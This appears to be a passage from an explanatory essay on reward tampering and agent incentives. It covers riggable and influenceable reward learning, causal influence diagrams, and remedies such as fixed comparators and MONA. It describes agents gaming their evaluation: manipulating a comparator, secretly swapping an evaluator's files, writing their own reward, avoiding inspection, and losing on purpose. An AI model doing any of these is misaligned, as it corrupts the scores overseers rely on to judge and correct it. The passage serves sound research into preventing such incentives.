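*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while already acting on it. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer. The child can earn 10 under the banker's reward function, but only 1 under the doctor's.

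A learning process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the agent's actions make no difference to the average reward function it will end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Which applies to the child depends on what the parents might say.

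| Parents' answers | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable, because the odds are the same but the parents may disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable, because the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask |

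The same analysis applies to the evaluator's comparator. If the evaluator recalculates the comparator after the agent moves, the agent's score is "result minus 10" if it keeps the door open and "result minus 3" if it closes the door. The agent can therefore choose its own scoring rule, so the process is riggable. If the evaluator fixes the comparator at 10, the rule is "result minus 10" whichever move the agent makes, so the process is uninfluenceable.

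Closing the door is worse under both rules. Under the strict rule, keeping it open scores −2 on average and closing it scores −7. Under the lenient rule, the scores are 5 and 0. The agent closes the door because it compares 0 under the lenient rule with −2 under the strict one. If the agent would always earn more than 3 behind the door, as it does with the two boxes, closing the door is what Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent never does this if it maximises its expected reward and its learning process is unriggable. Conversely, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces an agent that does.

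They also tested simulated agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and the parents to the east and west. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent went straight for the money without asking them, because this let it remain half convinced that it should be a banker. It valued this outcome at 4.9, but the outcome was worth −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. Similarly, an agent at the door could gain by avoiding an inspection that would raise its comparator.

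Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function normally rewards it when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, but the agent prefers to reverse the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

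An agent can raise its average ratio, but not lower its average regret, by swapping the comparators used to judge it on different days. Suppose it earns 8 out of a possible 10 on an easy day and 4 out of a possible 5 on a hard day, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. If it secretly swaps the two comparators in the evaluator's files, its average regret is still 1.5, because the average comparator hasn't changed. But its average ratio rises from 0.8 to 1, because its better result is now divided by the smaller comparator.

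Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write in its own. If it is told to maximise the reward that would have been written there if nobody had switched it on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. In the door example, the evaluator could similarly use the amount that would have been achievable if the agent had never touched the door. That amount might be 10, or 3 if the wind would have shut the door anyway, but in both cases closing the door leaves the agent 5 worse off.

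This remedy again requires the evaluator to know about something that didn't happen. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so the designers have to decide a great deal in advance. If the evaluator can still correct a mistaken comparator, the agent may therefore be able to influence those corrections, unless the evaluator accounts for them as consistently as the estimates above.

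### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Researchers can look for such incentives before they have any numbers by drawing a causal influence diagram. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains, these diagrams use arrows to show what affects what, and have separate nodes for decisions, utilities and chance events in the environment. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent with decision $D$ and utility $U$ has such an incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

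$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U],$$

given what the agent knows when it decides. Here $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ changed as it would under $d$, but the agent's decision had its usual effect on everything else. They prove that a diagram allows for this incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the utility.

In the door example, the agent's utility is its result minus the comparator. If the evaluator fixes the comparator at the start, no causal path leads from the agent's decision to the comparator, so the agent has no control incentive on it. If the evaluator recalculates the comparator after the move, there is such a path. An agent that closes the door then scores $3 - 3 = 0$, but it would score $3 - 10 = -7$ if the comparator had kept its open-door value.

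The definition also applies to the perfect agent, which doesn't care whether the door is open. If it keeps the door open, it scores $10 - 10 = 0$, and with the other comparator it would score 7. The path therefore shows that the comparator gives the decision an extra effect on the score, but not that closing the door raises the score. To show that, we also need to know that closing it lowers the comparator by 7 and the result by only 5. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and requires knowing which variables affect which.

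*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a path shows only that the diagram allows for an incentive, not that a particular policy has it or exploits it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. If the evaluator never uses the scores to train or reward the agent, even a badly chosen comparator gives the agent no reason to close the door.

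If a diagram reveals a problem, designers can try to remove the path. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. This reward gives it an incentive to change users' opinions so that their clicks become more predictable. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The model must not include the effects of the system's earlier posts, just as a fixed comparator must describe the door as it was before the agent touched it. *The Veto Variable* describes a more general method, path-specific objectives, which leaves the unwanted path out of what the agent optimises.

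*MONA* (2025) proposes a method that resembles penalizing the agent at each step. The agent chooses each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, leaving the overseer to think ahead. The paper uses the path test to prove that such an agent has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them. At the door, an overseer who foresees the loss would mark the agent down by 7 for closing it. The agent wouldn't weigh this penalty against a more lenient comparator at the next step, because it ignores later scores. But it could still gain by influencing the approval it is about to receive, and the method depends on how well the overseer foresees the consequences of each action.

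An agent would still benefit from a lower comparator even if its decisions couldn't affect it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, distinguish between what an agent would like to control and what it can control. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, but usually has no way to bring it about. Similarly, an agent judged against a fixed 10 would score better if the figure were 3. It lacks an incentive to change the figure only because its decisions don't affect it, and it would gain one if it found a way to alter the evaluator's records.
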